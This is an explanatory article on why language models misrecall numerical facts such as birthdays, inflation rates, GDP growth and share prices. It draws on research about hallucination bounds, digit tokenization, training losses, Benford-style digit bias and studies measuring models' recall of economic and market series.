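The proof builds on Alan Turing's method for estimating what a sample has missed. If a birdwatcher records 1,000 sightings and 200 are of species seen only once, the estimated chance that the next sighting will be a new species is 20%, because many one-off species suggest that many others remain unseen. Similarly, if a fifth of the birthdays stated in the training data belong to people whose birthday appears just once, then roughly a fifth of comparable questions will be about people whose birthday doesn't appear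 at all. A model that answers those questions has to guess among 365 days.

In simplified notation, the bound is:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, E is the number of possible wrong answers to each question, and N is the number of training examples. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, a mismatch between the model's probabilities and how often its statements are right. Take 100 million training examples about birthdays, with s at 20%, 364 wrong dates for each person and no miscalibration:

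0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015 − 0 = 0.18

With a probability of at least 99%, the model will then get at least 18% of such questions wrong. These errors need not include the facts it saw only once. Those facts indicate how much the training data leaves out, and the bound applies even if the model has memorized all of them. If it also fails to store facts it has seen once, its error rate will be higher.

The theorem depends on several assumptions:

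- The facts are arbitrary, so no pattern helps to predict one from another.
- The training data contain no errors.
- The questions have the same distribution as the training examples.
- The model is well calibrated, which the usual training penalty encourages.

Birthdays fit the first assumption well, monthly inflation less so. May's rate is a useful clue to June's, so a model can often come close to a figure it never saw. The bound is cautious because it assumes error-free data, while models also copy mistakes from their training text. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version of the theory avoided this issue by treating anything the source documents could contain as true.

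*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) tested the relationship by experiment. Miao and Kearns trained very simple language models on 10,000 statements about films, each giving a title, actor, co-star, director, genre and year, and varied how often the statements repeated. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0% to 100%, the rate of false statements rose from about 0% to about 50%. The bound permits a rate below the share of facts seen once because it subtracts miscalibration from that share. Repeating as little as 5% of the training examples reduced false statements by up to 40%, further evidence that repetition affects errors directly.

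*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) concludes that simple counts from the training data are enough to estimate how often a well-calibrated model will hallucinate. Users don't have those counts, but they can often guess whether a figure is the kind that many people write about.

None of this makes false answers inevitable in a finished chatbot. A program that answered a fixed list of questions and replied "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. Later training can make a model abstain more often, although common tests do little to reward this.

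### Stored but out of reach

A model can store a fact in its parameters and still fail to recall it when asked. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested storage and recall separately, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, they gave a model the passage leading up to a fact and checked whether it could supply the fact, either by completing the sentence or by answering a question at the end of the passage. To test recall, they asked about the same fact without the passage.

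The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts by this measure, but they failed to recall 26–34% of them when they answered without first writing out their reasoning. The standard was strict, because a model had to be right more often than not on each of four questions, two of which asked for the fact in reverse. For example, a model that can say where the band Oasis played its first gig may fail when asked which famous band first played at the Boardwalk club. For inflation, the reverse of "What was U.S. inflation in June 2022?" would be "In which month did U.S. inflation reach 9.1%?"

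Recall failed most often for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of facts from the most visited Wikipedia pages and 94.5% from the least visited. Of the facts it had stored, it recalled 84.6% from the most visited pages but only 63.3% from the least visited. So a fact's frequency seems to affect how easily the model recalls it, as well as whether training stores it.

Reasoning before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts that reasoning models had stored but could not recall directly, and reduced the strongest models' failures to 11–12% of all facts. Rewording a question made no significant difference, so it is unlikely to help a user much.

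These results look much better than those for scholarly references, probably mainly because of the choice of facts. Developers value Wikipedia and often include it several times in the training data. The researchers also excluded facts that change over time, such as a country's current inflation rate. The high storage figures are therefore encouraging for encyclopedia questions but provide little evidence about questions such as a small company's quarterly revenue.

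### When the web gives more than one answer

The reasoning also assumes that the web contains a single answer to each question. Pan and colleagues built their test, ElephantBench, from 1,094 questions on which sources disagree. For example, one source gives Mother Teresa's date of birth as August 26, 1910, and another gives August 27. A model achieved complete recall if it gave every documented account and nothing false, and partial recall if it gave only some of the accounts.

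Of the 32 models, Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did best. It gave every account on 52.38% of questions, only some accounts on 45.25%, and failed on 2.38%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 were close behind, with complete answers to about 50% of questions. Larger models did better, and reasoning raised GPT-5.6 Sol's complete recall by 14 percentage points. But none of the 32 models gave a complete answer to 206 of the questions.

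Recalling only one of the two accounts is not always a fault, since someone who asks for a date of birth usually wants one date, and the other account may be a mistake. The test measured whether a model could produce both accounts and did not assess which deserved more trust.

For statistics, it matters which account a model leaves out. Pan and colleagues counted the pages supporting each side in their web collection. Recall tended to be more partial when more pages supported the more common account, and more complete when more pages supported the rarer one. They had no access to the models' training data, so this is an association, but it fits the other evidence on repetition.

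An economic growth figure first released as 2.0% may have appeared in hundreds of news stories, and the revised value of 2.9% in a few tables. If the same pattern holds, a model will tend to give the agency's original 2.0% without mentioning the later revision.

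## Why are numbers and dated values harder to recall than names?

Models fail to recall many figures because few web pages repeat them. But figures would be harder to recall than names even if they appeared as often, partly because of the way models read and write digits and partly because the training text contains so many similar figures.

### Digits as tokens

Language models differ in how they split numbers into tokens. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Qwen models and early Llama models use one token per digit, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's latest open models have a separate token for every number of one, two or three digits. The first method splits a revenue figure of 48217 into five tokens, and the second splits it into two, "482" and "17".

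A model writes the leading digits of a number before the number's length is fixed. The token "482" could begin 48217 or 482170. The figure is right only if every part is right. If a model had a 98% chance of getting each of five digits right, independently, it would get the whole figure right only about 90% of the time.

Names, like numbers, often take several tokens, but the later tokens of a name tend to be easy to predict. Once a model has written "Flor" in an answer about an Italian city, "ence" is close to certain. A model that has retained half of a name can often complete it from what it has learned about spelling and other names. Half of a revenue figure gives hardly any clue to the rest, since almost any digit could follow "48". Mistakes are also easier to see in names. "Florance" is obviously a misspelling, but if a model writes 48271 instead of 48217, the number still looks plausible.

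### A near miss costs as much as a wild one

The standard training penalty, or loss, makes no distinction between close and distant mistakes. Suppose the training text gives an inflation rate of 3.0%, and the model writes one digit per token. For the first digit, the loss is:

L = −ln p(3)

where p(3) is the probability that the model gave to the digit 3. The formula ignores how the model divided the remaining probability among the other digits. Here are two imaginary models, each of which gives a 40% probability to one wrong digit:

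| | Right digit, 3 | Wrong digit | Standard loss | Distance term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 4, at 40% | 0.51 | 0.4 |
| Model B | 60% | 9, at 40% | 0.51 | 2.4 |

Model A sometimes misses a figure slightly, answering 4.0%, and Model B sometimes misses it by much more, answering 9.0%, but training penalizes them equally. This matters only when a model is unsure of the figure, because the loss itself does not favor wrong answers that are closer to the correct one.

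The last column shows one proposed remedy, Number Token Loss, which adds a term for distance:

L = −ln p(g) + α × Σ p(v) × |v − g|

Here g is the correct digit, v ranges over the digits 0 to 9, and α is the weight on the extra term. The table gives the sum before weighting by α.

Zheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *DEL*, argue against penalizing a wrong digit by its numerical distance from the correct one, because digits often serve as symbols. In a date, address or serial number, if the correct digit is 3, 4 is as wrong as 9. Their Digit Entropy Loss instead adds a penalty for each wrong digit that grows with the probability the model assigns to it. It also gives more weight to digits before the decimal point than after it.

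Zheng and colleagues trained five models on math problems with each loss and tested them on seven math benchmarks. Compared with the standard loss, Digit Entropy Loss raised average accuracy by 1.7 to 3.8 percentage points, and Number Token Loss raised it by 0.5 to 2.2. On a set of grade-school problems, Digit Entropy Loss also brought answers closer to the correct values on average, while Number Token Loss left them slightly further away, even though it penalizes distance from the correct value. These gains are modest, and they come from problems a model can work out, not from tests of recall. No loss can supply a figure missing from the training text.

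Models can also learn which digits matter without any change to the loss. *MoMaTune* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) changed single digits in records of numerical measurements and tracked how far a model's internal representation moved. In a number such as 0.4271, adding one to the first decimal place changes the value 1,000 times as much as adding one to the fourth. In a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, the first edit moved the representation only about twice as far as the second. After more training on such records with the ordinary loss, the first edit moved it nearly 18 times as far as the second. So part of the problem is probably that ordinary training text contains too little numerical data, or too little of the right kind.

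### A habit of small digits

When a model is unsure of a digit, its guess depends partly on which digits are common in its training text. In many kinds of real data, including population counts and economic records, the first digits of numbers follow a pattern called Benford's law:

P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

The formula gives the share of numbers that start with the digit d. About 30% start with 1, and fewer than 5% start with 9. *Benford's Curse* (Shao, Lu and Yang, 2025) found a similar skew in a 22.4-terabyte public collection of training data.

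Shao and colleagues then tested whether models reproduce the skew. They gave six open models seven kinds of math problem, with over 1,000 examples of each, chosen so that every digit from 0 to 9 appeared equally often in the right answers. A model with no bias would write each digit about 10% of the time. The digit 1 often made up more than 12% of the digits Mistral-7B wrote, while 8 and 9 appeared far too rarely. The skew was stronger among the first wrong digits in incorrect answers. In one example, Llama 3.1 8B had to double the last number in a list that ended with 1.81 and 8.26, but it used 1.81 instead of 8.26.

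Shao and colleagues traced the habit mainly to the final layers of the network. In four models, they switched off the 0.01% of neurons most strongly tied to the digit 1. On one task, this reduced the share of 1s in Mistral-7B's answers from 21.6% to 10.7%. Depending on the model and task, it corrected 0.2% to 5% of all answers but also made some right answers wrong, so overall accuracy changed by between −1.4 and +1.3 percentage points. The habit therefore seems to cause some wrong numbers, but not many. They do not claim to have proved that the training text causes the habit, because that would require training models on altered text.

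The models in this experiment were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the tasks involved calculation. With real statistics, the same bias might help. If about 30% of company revenues start with 1, a guess that favors 1 will be right more often than one that treats all digits alike, though it will be wrong more often for companies whose revenue starts with 8 or 9.

A model's guesses may also be skewed toward numbers that are common in its training text. Round numbers, common dates and small whole numbers dominate the numerical content of that text, according to *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026), a survey of research on how models handle numbers. A model that cannot recall the exact figure may therefore be more likely to answer "3%" than "3.2%".

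### Neighboring months

News reports describe inflation in nearly the same words every month:

- In the year to May 2023, U.S. consumer prices rose 4.0 percent.
- In the year to June 2023, U.S. consumer prices rose 3.0 percent.
- In the year to July 2023, U.S. consumer prices rose 3.2 percent.

Sentences that report a rate each month may differ only in the month and the value. Training on each sentence adjusts the same parameters, so what a model learns from the May report also affects its answers about June. To recall that June's rate was 3.0, the model must have linked that value to June in particular.

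A person's name is usually a better cue for a model's recall than a date. Texts that mention Dante often mention Florence too, when they discuss his family, politics or exile, and each of these texts strengthens the link between the two names. But "June 2023" appears alongside thousands of unrelated figures. Names in a numbered series, such as Gerard I and Gerard III of Guelders, can be poor cues too.

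Suppose a model's memory of these months has blurred, so that June's value gets 50% of the weight, May's 30% and July's 20%. The weights are invented, but they show what can go wrong:

| What happens | Answer for June 2023 |
|---|---|
| The model gives a neighboring month's value | 4.0% or 3.2% |
| It combines the first digit from May with the second from July | 4.2% |
| It has retained only a rough level for mid-2023 | about 3.3% |

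If the model keeps each month's digits together, half of its replies will be right, 30% will be May's figure and 20% will be July's. If it loses track of which digits belong together, it will write 4 as the first digit 30% of the time and 2 as the second digit 20% of the time, so 6% of replies will be 4.2%, which was not the rate in any of the three months. The last row is the weighted average:

0.5 × 3.0 + 0.3 × 4.0 + 0.2 × 3.2 = 3.34

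A researcher who averages many replies would also get about 3.3%, even if the model never gave that answer.

All these answers look plausible, and 4.0% and 3.2% are official figures for other months. How much the confusion matters depends on the series. A country's population usually changes by a percent or two a year at most, so last year's figure is nearly right. The inflation rate fell by one percentage point between May and June 2023, and a share price or a temperature can change more than that overnight.

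There is little direct evidence of this kind of interference in economic series. Smith and colleagues' account of overlapping representations predicts it, but they tested scholarly references. A model could also give a neighboring month's value as a sensible guess for a month whose value it never learned.

### One quantity, several correct values

A model may also recall a correct figure that answers a slightly different question. The inflation figures below are real, and the rest are invented:

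| Question | One correct answer | Another correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| How much had U.S. prices risen in June 2023? | 0.2% (since May, seasonally adjusted) | 3.0% (over 12 months, not adjusted) |
| What was the unemployment rate in January? | 3.9% (seasonally adjusted) | 4.4% (not adjusted) |
| What was the euro worth in March? | $1.08 (monthly average) | $1.10 (last day of the month) |
| What did the share cost on that day? | $400 (price at the time) | $100 (adjusted for a later split) |

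Seasonal adjustment removes patterns that repeat every year, such as the loss of temporary jobs after Christmas. In a four-for-one stock split, a company replaces each share with four, each worth a quarter as much. Data providers then usually divide the earlier prices by four so that charts don't show a false crash. A share price of $400 before the split therefore appears as $400 in news stories from the time and as $100 in tables published after the split.

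Two versions of the same figure can end up in the training text, often without a label, as with first-release and revised figures for economic growth. Each version is then repeated less often than a single agreed figure would be, and if a question doesn't specify a version, the model can choose only by which is more common. A city may also have two names, but either one identifies it, whereas an investor would draw very different conclusions from a price of $100 than from a price of $400.

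A more precise question can help, such as one that asks for "the closing price at the time, before any later splits" or "the 12-month rate, not seasonally adjusted". It makes clear which figure to give and makes the answer easier to check, but it won't help the model recall a figure it never learned.

### Recall errors and arithmetic errors

Some wrong numbers come from faulty calculation rather than faulty recall. Suppose a price index stood at 300 in one June and 309 in the next. The inflation rate is:

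(309 / 300 − 1) × 100 = 3.0%

If a price index rose from 300 to 309, inflation was 3.0%. A model that recalls both values correctly but divides badly makes an arithmetic error. A model that recalls the second value as 312 and divides correctly makes a recall error and answers 4.0%. The calculation magnifies the recall error, turning a 1% error in the index into an inflation rate that is a third too high.

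The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A calculator fixes bad division, and longer reasoning often helps too. Ni tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 on basic numerical tasks such as adding, comparing and converting numbers. On unusually long numbers, Gemini 3's share of exact answers rose from 63% at its lowest reasoning setting to 85% at its highest, but on numbers of ordinary length, more reasoning reduced the share from 92.5% to 86.4%. The highest setting also used about 21 times as many tokens as the lowest.

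Better number tokens may also help. *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* (2025) describes a method that represents any number as one token, based on the binary format in which computers store decimals. Even small models that used it learned to do basic arithmetic almost perfectly.

None of these remedies can supply a share's price on a particular day in 2011. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning can help a model reach a stored fact that it fails to recall directly, but no procedure can derive an arbitrary closing price.

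### How much worse do numbers do?

The evidence that models are worse at numbers than at other facts is less conclusive than the mechanisms might suggest, and much of it comes from old models. Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, built a test called AuthenHallu from 800 question-answer pairs in real conversations. They found hallucinations in 251 of the answers (31.4%). The rate was 60% both for questions about dates, time and the calendar and for math and number problems.

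The conversations took place between April and August 2023, and almost half were with Vicuna-13B, a small open model. The topic names might also mislead. The date questions often contain "today", "yesterday", "tomorrow" and "current", so many users were probably asking what day it was, which a model can't know without access to a clock. The math problems tested calculation. Finance and investment, the topic closest to share prices and revenues, had a rate of 28%, slightly below average, but many of those questions may have been requests for advice. The rates for single topics are also rough, because the 400 conversations were spread over 24 topics.

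In *Remember This Event That Year?*, Beniwal, Patel and colleagues (2024) tested recall of dated statistics more directly. Their dataset, TempUN, draws on Our World in Data, a website that publishes figures on global issues such as health, the economy and climate. They asked 12 models released between 2022 and 2024 to choose the value of an indicator in a given country and year from four options. Open models chose correctly 27% of the time on average and closed models 28%, compared with 25% for random guessing.

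These averages count abstentions as failures, so they understate how often the models were right when they answered. GPT-4 chose the right value for 29% of the questions and a wrong one for 35%, and for the other 36% it replied that the information was not available. When it chose a value, it was right about 45% of the time. Llama 3 70B, the best model, was right on 40% of all questions and never abstained.

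The marking may have lowered some scores too. GPT-4 scored only 2% on questions about whether a value was higher in one year than in the next, where random guessing would score about 50%. Beniwal and colleagues counted only exact matches with the expected answer, and GPT-4 may often have worded its replies differently. Some questions were also ambiguous, such as one about France's GDP per capita in 2011 in dollars that didn't specify whether to adjust for inflation or for differences in living costs between countries. TempUN still suggests that models of that period remembered yearly statistics poorly, but it has no comparable questions about names.

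Petroni and colleagues' 2019 test did allow such a comparison, and BERT-large did far worse on birth dates than on birthplaces. For a more recent one, Sugiura, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?*, used 3,968 Japanese quiz questions, of which 141 had numerical answers:

| Who answered | Numerical answers | All questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, full question | 92.2% | 95.0% |
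| Sarashina2 70B, full question | 83.7% | 91.8% |
| GPT-4o, first half of the question | 66.7% | 76.0% |
| GPT-4o, first quarter of the question | 18.4% | 44.2% |
| Human players | 39.7% | 41.6% |

When given the full question, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, got about four fewer numerical questions right than its overall rate would predict, which could be chance. The gap is clearer for Sarashina2, a Japanese model. It is widest when GPT-4o saw only the first quarter of the question, but that part may reveal the topic without revealing which quantity is needed. The human players could decide when to answer, so their scores aren't directly comparable with the models' scores. Some questions also required counting, such as how many U.S. states have a coastline, so not every wrong answer was a failure to recall a figure.

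Fastowski, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2025), however, found in *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* that models' answers about numerical facts held up better than other kinds as temperature rose. They took questions that five fairly small models, including GPT-4o-mini, had answered correctly at temperature zero. They then raised the temperature in steps, asking each question ten times at every step, to see when the models began to answer wrongly.

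This doesn't contradict the other results, because Fastowski and colleagues left out every question that a model initially got wrong. Numbers may be harder to learn but stable once learned. The number of days in a leap year, for example, has one correct value, appears often on the web, and has no values for neighboring months that a model could confuse it with. A monthly statistic or an old share price usually has none of these advantages.

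## How accurately do models recall economic and market series?

Models can recall well-known recent figures almost exactly, but they do much worse on volatile series and old share prices. The most detailed evidence comes from two 2025 studies of models released in 2024. The error sizes they report are therefore out of date, but the studies also show which figures models retain and how their mistakes arise.

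### Four U.S. series since the 1940s

Crane and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without web search, for the quarterly values of four series:

- **Unemployment:** the average rate over the quarter
- **Inflation:** the rise in consumer prices over four quarters
- **Economic growth:** the change in the economy's total output since the previous quarter, adjusted for inflation and expressed as an annual rate
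- **Industrial production:** the change in industrial output since the previous quarter, also as an annual rate

The prompt asked for the fully revised value, told the model to reason step by step and required a single number. The researchers repeated each query ten times and averaged the answers. They then measured the typical miss with the root mean squared error (RMSE):

RMSE = √[ (1/n) × Σ (answer − actual)² ]

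Squaring gives large misses extra weight. If a model is exactly right for three quarters and two points off for a fourth, its average error is 0.5 points but its RMSE is 1.0. These are the results in percentage points:

| Decade | Unemployment | Inflation | Economic growth | Industrial production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940s | 0.67 | 1.41 | 4.37 | 14.66 |
| 1950s | 0.36 | 1.46 | 3.68 | 13.45 |
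| 1960s | 0.11 | 0.38 | 3.12 | 7.41 |
| 1970s | 0.27 | 1.19 | 3.54 | 7.59 |
| 1980s | 0.12 | 0.91 | 2.36 | 5.25 |
| 1990s | 0.08 | 0.23 | 1.12 | 3.74 |
| 2000s | 0.10 | 0.30 | 1.28 | 2.77 |
| 2010s | 0.07 | 0.15 | 1.07 | 2.60 |

For the 2010s, the typical error on unemployment was less than 0.1 percentage points, the precision to which newspapers report the rate. An error of one point on growth is much more serious. The U.S. economy grew by a little over 2% a year in that decade, so a one-point error can make an ordinary quarter look weak or strong.

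Part of the gap between the series comes from how economists define them. A 0.5% rise in output in one quarter is an annual rate of about 2% ((1.005⁴ − 1) × 100 = 2.02), so expressing quarterly growth as an annual rate multiplies any error by about four. Inflation over four quarters moves slowly because each value shares three of its four quarters with the next, so even a rough memory of the period gives a close answer. Claude's answers on growth and industrial production followed recessions and recoveries but missed many of the swings from one quarter to the next.

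The errors for early decades are harder to interpret because the web has less text about the economy of the 1950s, and that economy was also more volatile. If a model's answer is in effect an average of several neighboring quarters, its error will be larger when the real figures fluctuate more, even if its memory is no worse. The table gives some support to volatility as an explanation. Prices were much steadier for most of the 1960s than in the 1970s and 1980s, and errors on unemployment and inflation were lower for the 1960s, even though that decade is further back.

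For a given series and period, many of the errors were in the same direction. Claude's inflation figures for the decades before the 1990s were often half a point to a point too high, and its growth figures for the years since the 1980s were about 0.3 points too high. Its figures for industrial production in the 1950s were nearly four points too low on average.

### How two correct figures become a wrong one

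Crane and colleagues asked the model separately for the first release and the revised value of each quarter's growth. For the 2010s, the RMSE was 0.55 points for first releases and 1.07 for revised values. For the 1980s and 1990s, the model did slightly better on revised values. They suggest that first releases have become more common in training data since about 2000 because online news concentrates on them.

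To test whether the model kept the two versions apart, the researchers looked for the weighted average of the official figures that best matched its answers for 1980 to 2019. When they asked for revised values, the best match was:

answer ≈ 0.408 × first release + 0.592 × revised value

A model that kept the versions apart would have weights close to 0 and 1. Suppose that the agency first announced growth of 2.0% and later revised it to 3.0%. The formula gives:

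0.408 × 2.0 + 0.592 × 3.0 = 2.59

The agency never published 2.59%. When the researchers asked for the first release instead, the weights were 0.656 and 0.344, which gives 2.34%. In this example, changing the question changed the answer by only 0.25 percentage points, although the correct answers are a full percentage point apart.

The weights describe a tendency over 160 quarters, and individual answers were often far from the formula's values. Averaging may also exaggerate the blending, because if some answers were first releases and others were revised values, their average would look like a blend. In that case, a user who asks only once could get a real figure but the wrong version.

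Claude may also blend growth figures from neighboring quarters, since its figures were smoother than the real ones. To test this, the researchers told the model to use no information from after the quarter in question, then calculated how far growth in the following quarter differed from professional forecasts. Hardly anyone could have foreseen that difference, so it should be unrelated to the model's answer for the earlier quarter if the model followed the instruction.

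For 1990 to 2024, excluding 2020, answers about a quarter's growth were about 0.16 points higher for each point of unexpected growth in the following quarter, holding the first quarter's actual growth constant. This evidence is preliminary. The link appeared only with controls for recent growth and forecasters' expectations, and it disappeared in a single analysis of all the years from 1960 to 2024. The test also assumes that forecasters made good use of the information available at the time.

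Claude also made mistakes about when figures came out. For every day in a 60-week period starting in January 2014, the researchers asked which month's figure was the latest available for each of 13 economic indicators. On 20.2% of days, for at least one indicator, most replies named a month whose figure had not yet been released. This happened on less than 7% of days for any single indicator, but the combined share was higher because the errors fell on different days for different indicators.

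The opposite mistake, giving an old figure when a newer one was available, was more common. In some replies the stated reason was caution, so the researchers told the model to give the newer figure whenever it was at least 51% sure. This improved its answers about construction spending but worsened those about inflation. A model can therefore give the wrong answer to a question such as "What was the latest inflation rate when the central bank met that day?" even if it recalls every monthly rate correctly.

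### Index levels and share prices

The other study found much better recall. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model whose training data ended in October 2023. In the basic test, the prompt gave only the name of a quantity and a date. The table shows the average size of the errors before and after the cutoff, in percentage points for the first four rows and as a percentage of the actual value for the rest:

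| Quantity | January 1990 to September 2023 | October 2023 to February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 0.03 points | 0.26 points |
| Inflation | 0.04 points | 0.38 points |
| Interest rate on 10-year government bonds | 0.06 points | 0.48 points |
| Economic growth | 0.15 points | 0.95 points |
| New homes started | 3.9% | 8.5% |
| Dow Jones index, daily close | 0.5% | 13.0% |
| S&P 500 index, daily close | 0.6% | 16.9% |
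| Nasdaq Composite index, daily close | 1.8% | 20.5% |
| Monthly change in the number of jobs | 66.3% | 97.4% |

GPT-4o reproduced the first-release figure for the monthly change in jobs almost perfectly from October 2014 to September 2023, with an average error of 0.00% over those 108 months. The large error for the whole period in the last row comes from earlier years, and part of it may be due to measuring the error as a percentage. If the economy added 10,000 jobs in a month and the model answers 30,000, the error is 200%, although 20,000 jobs is a small number relative to the whole economy.

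Models also recall stock indices more accurately for later years. In a related test that split the period, the average error was 1.39% for the 1990s, 0.67% for 2000 to 2008, and no more than 0.05% from 2009 onward. When the S&P 500 stands at 4,000, an error of 0.6% is about 24 points and an error of 0.05% is two points.

Models that recalled a series' levels did not always recall its changes. When Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked for the S&P 500's monthly return, the average error was 3.4% before the cutoff and 3.2% after it, so memory did not reduce the error. However, GPT-4o got the direction right in 85% of months before the cutoff. For recent years, asking for the two closing levels and calculating the return would probably have given a better answer.

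The model still gave an S&P 500 level for 292 of 354 trading days after the cutoff. The market had risen, and those answers were 17% too low on average.

Individual shares varied far more than indices. The researchers asked for month-end prices of seven large technology companies, first with no other information and then with the closing prices of the previous two months:

| Company and first year tested | Average error, date only | Average error, with two earlier prices |
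|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2012 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Alphabet, 2004 | 1.8% | 0.8% |
| Amazon, 1997 | 8.0% | 3.1% |
| Tesla, 2010 | 10.0% | 2.3% |
| Nvidia, 1999 | 23.9% | 8.8% |
| Microsoft, 1990 | 26.6% | 4.6% |
| Apple, 1990 | 36.4% | 5.9% |

Apple has the largest error, even though it is one of the most discussed companies in the world. Its test goes back to 1990, and Lopez-Lira and colleagues suggest that older prices make up a smaller part of the training data.

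Stock splits are another likely cause, although the study did not test this. Apple split its shares four times between 1990 and 2023, so one old share became 112. A price of $100 from before all four splits appears as about $0.89 in an adjusted table. If GPT-4o gave the adjusted price when the researchers expected the original one, its answer would be 99% too low. Even if only a minority of its answers had this error, they could account for most of Apple's average error. The model's answers for Apple were 35% too low on average, which is consistent with this explanation. Meta, which had the smallest error, did not split its shares in this period.

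GPT-4o's answers about Nvidia's share price after the October 2023 cutoff fit the same explanation. Nvidia split each share into ten in June 2024, and the answers were on average more than five times the real price.

A test limited to recent prices measured recall better for Apple and the other six companies. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *ExAnte*, asked models for the seven companies' closing prices on 251 trading days between September 2022 and September 2023, when none of them split its shares. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recalled 88% of the prices correctly, GPT-4o 79%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 53%, and Llama models almost none. They chose this period because recall was more consistent for prices after 2021, so the scores are weak evidence of how well models recall older prices, such as Apple's in 1995.

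### Why the two studies differ

For unemployment, the studies agree fairly well. They differ most on growth, where GPT-4o's average error was 0.15 points and Claude's RMSE was still above one point in the 2010s. Crane and colleagues mention the model and the prompt as possible reasons, but there are several others:

- **Period.** GPT-4o's test began in 1990, which leaves out the decades with the largest errors in the Federal Reserve study.
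- **Version.** Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked for first releases of growth and inflation. In the Federal Reserve study, asking for first releases halved the error on growth in the 2010s.
- **Definition.** In at least one of their tests, they used growth over a full year. That moves much less than growth in one quarter at an annual rate.
- **Frequency.** They asked for monthly unemployment and inflation, the figures that news reports print. A quarterly average appears less often, so a model may have to recall three monthly figures and average them.
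- **Measure of error.** An average error is never larger than the RMSE of the same answers, and it is much smaller when a few answers are far off.

Temperature probably matters little. Lopez-Lira and colleagues set it to zero, but in the Federal Reserve study Claude's growth figures were almost equally accurate at zero and one.

Because of these differences, the two studies can't show whether GPT-4o recalled data better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude did better on share prices, where Liu and colleagues asked both models the same questions.

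### Where recall really ends

The drop in accuracy at the cutoff is clear evidence that the models were recalling figures and not just guessing well. But Claude's errors grew in the year before its official cutoff in April 2024, which suggests that recall weakens before the official date.

*HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) measured where recall ends in models from several companies. Each model received only a date and had to say, 20 times, which way things went afterward. A model's effective cutoff was the last month for which its recall rate was above a minimal level. These cutoffs were up to eight months earlier than the ones the companies had published, and they spanned 22 months across the companies.

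*Reading or Remembering?* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) took a more direct approach, searching the publicly available training data of OLMo-2, an open model, for phrases from the Federal Reserve's policy documents. The latest document found was from November 2, 2022, a year before the model's stated cutoff. Up to 2022, the data contained phrases from 183 of 189 policy statements but from only 69 of 183 sets of minutes, the longer accounts of the same meetings. News reports quote the statements more, which may explain the difference.

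A figure from the last year before a model's cutoff therefore deserves more suspicion than one from a few years earlier. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, recalled figures for quarters in 2021 and 2022 better than those for the most recent quarters in its training data.

### Recall or a good guess?

A model can give a close answer without remembering the value. The simplest guess is to repeat the previous period's value, which is called persistence. In a test of dated economic facts and share prices, *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that persistence was enough to choose the right option for 47% of the numerical questions.

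Persistence forecasts, which simply repeat the last known value, can be hard to beat even with a good forecasting method. In *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation*, Lin, Yin and colleagues (2026) predicted a U.S. index of consumer confidence over 147 months. Repeating the previous month's value gave an average error of 3.26 points, compared with 2.94 for their own system, the most accurate of those compared.

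GPT-4o's answers on the S&P 500 show how misleading a small error can be. When the prompt included the index's level on the previous two days, the results were:

| | Average error | Right direction |
|---|---|---|
| Before the cutoff | 0.50% | 81% of days |
| After the cutoff | 0.64% | 54% of days |

GPT-4o's errors are almost the same size before and after its training cutoff, although it can't have recalled the later figures. It could come close by staying near the previous day's level, because the index usually moves by less than 1% in a day. Its accuracy on the direction of the change differs much more between the two periods, because the previous day's level doesn't show whether the index then rose or fell.

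The same reasoning applies to the table of share prices. GPT-4o's error on Apple's share price fell from 36% to 6% when the prompt included two earlier prices. Guessing a price near the last one would explain much of that drop, but GPT-4o also got the direction right in 84% of months, so it must have been recalling something as well.

Researchers often compare a model with random guessing, which can be too easy to beat, so Arunkumar and colleagues looked for a better baseline. They named a quarter between 2000 and 2024 and asked models whether U.S. growth was first reported as above or below 2%. They scored the answers by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen quarter above 2% than to a randomly chosen quarter below it. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recall gives 1.

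They put the same questions to ChronoGPT, a family of small models that its developers train only on text from before fixed dates. Some versions could not have seen the answers:

| Source of the answers | AUC |
|---|---|
| A persistence rule that uses only earlier growth figures | 0.45 |
| ChronoGPT, with training data that always ends before the year in question | 0.48 |
| ChronoGPT, with training data to 2011 | 0.64 |
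| ChronoGPT, with training data to 2024 | 0.64 |
| Seven ordinary open models | 0.66–0.83 |

The version with data to 2011 could have learned about growth in the first years of the test. Its data did not cover 2012 to 2024, yet it still scored 0.60 for those years. The researchers attribute this to associations with dates and periods. For instance, a model might lean toward "above" for certain years or quarters of the year and happen to be right more often than not.

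A score of 0.66 is therefore weak evidence of recall, while 0.83 is fairly strong. Six of the seven ordinary models clearly beat the ChronoGPT models that could not know the answers, but after correction for multiple comparisons, none of the seven clearly beat the ChronoGPT version with data to 2024. The ordinary models seem to have remembered which years had strong growth. It is unclear whether they remembered individual quarters, because few years contained a useful mix of strong and weak ones.

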